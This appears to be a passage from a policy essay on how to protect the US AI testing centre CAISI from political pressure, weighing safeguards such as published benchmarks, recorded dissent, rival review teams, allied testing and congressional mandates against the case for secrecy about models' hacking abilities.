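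Leaders can also read an accurate assessment and reject its implications, which is a normal part of politics. Lutnick was entitled to weigh CAISI's results against other risks, as long as he did not misrepresent them.

The test does not detect self-censorship. A scientist who has seen a director removed after four days may soften a finding without being told to, perhaps without noticing.

### Safeguards and their limits

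Published methods make tampering easier to catch. When CAISI announces its benchmarks in advance and then tests an open-weight model, outsiders can run the public tests and compare scores. They cannot do this with unreleased American models, for which political pressure is likely to be strongest.

Recorded dissent shows readers that experts disagree and why. Judging by the Iraq estimate, a dissent should appear in every version, including the one-page summary that a busy leader actually reads. Including it takes almost no effort, though analysts who fear for their jobs may decline to sign one.

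A rival team can check the first team's work, but whoever chooses its members can also determine its conclusions. In 1976 the CIA gave Team B, a group of outside experts, access to its secrets on Soviet weapons. Most of the group already thought the agency was too optimistic. Team B suggested that the Soviet Union might have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, about twice the number it turned out to have.

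An ally's experts can be better rivals to a government's own experts than a second domestic body would be, because the home government does not choose their staff. As long as Britain's AISI can test American models and publish its findings, the US government gains less by silencing CAISI, its own testing body. That protection would disappear if the unpublished American scheme stopped companies from sharing their models with Britain.

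Congress could protect CAISI by writing its duties into law. A bill that a House committee approved in June would do this, Roll Call reports, and would rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill would also commission a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST, and some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Energy, State or Defense departments. The Institute for Progress wants the White House to define each agency's role. Clear duties would reduce the duplication that some officials see in the June order, but would not by themselves prevent a president from replacing the director.

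Congress could require CAISI by law to assess every model above a certain ability and send the result to the relevant committees within, say, 30 days, so that assessments would not depend on an official requesting them. Congress could also place a small rival team in its own auditor, the GAO. The president cannot remove the GAO's head, who serves a 15-year term.

### When secrecy is necessary

Officials have a strong argument against demands for openness, because a full report on a model's hacking ability could show criminals which weaknesses to exploit and foreign spies which model to steal. The companies that found flaws in widely used cryptography in 2026 kept their methods secret for the same reason, and few cryptographers would want those methods published before the flaws are fixed.

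But this is an argument for withholding particular details. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that officials have for decades published the limits that trigger export controls, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping their assessment methods secret. The government could likewise publish how capable a model must be before the NSA reviews it, but keep the test questions secret.

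Companies can design products to fall just below published limits, as Nvidia did with the H20. Keeping the limits secret doesn't entirely prevent this, since a company that often deals with the NSA will learn roughly what they are, while a new competitor will not.

Officials could also publish the date of each assessment, who requested it and whether any agency dissented. A hacker would learn almost nothing from those facts, and publishing them would have settled much of the argument over what CAISI had found before Lutnick's letter. If even those facts are too sensitive to publish, members of the congressional intelligence committees can read the full report in private, and a judge can examine secret evidence if a company challenges an order. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to guarantee disclosure and court review whenever the government restricts a model.

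At the 3 December meeting, the Super Intelligence Force and the companies repeated the official reassurance about the cryptographic discoveries. The reassurance may well be right, but it came from officials whose job is to keep the American industry ahead and from companies in that industry.
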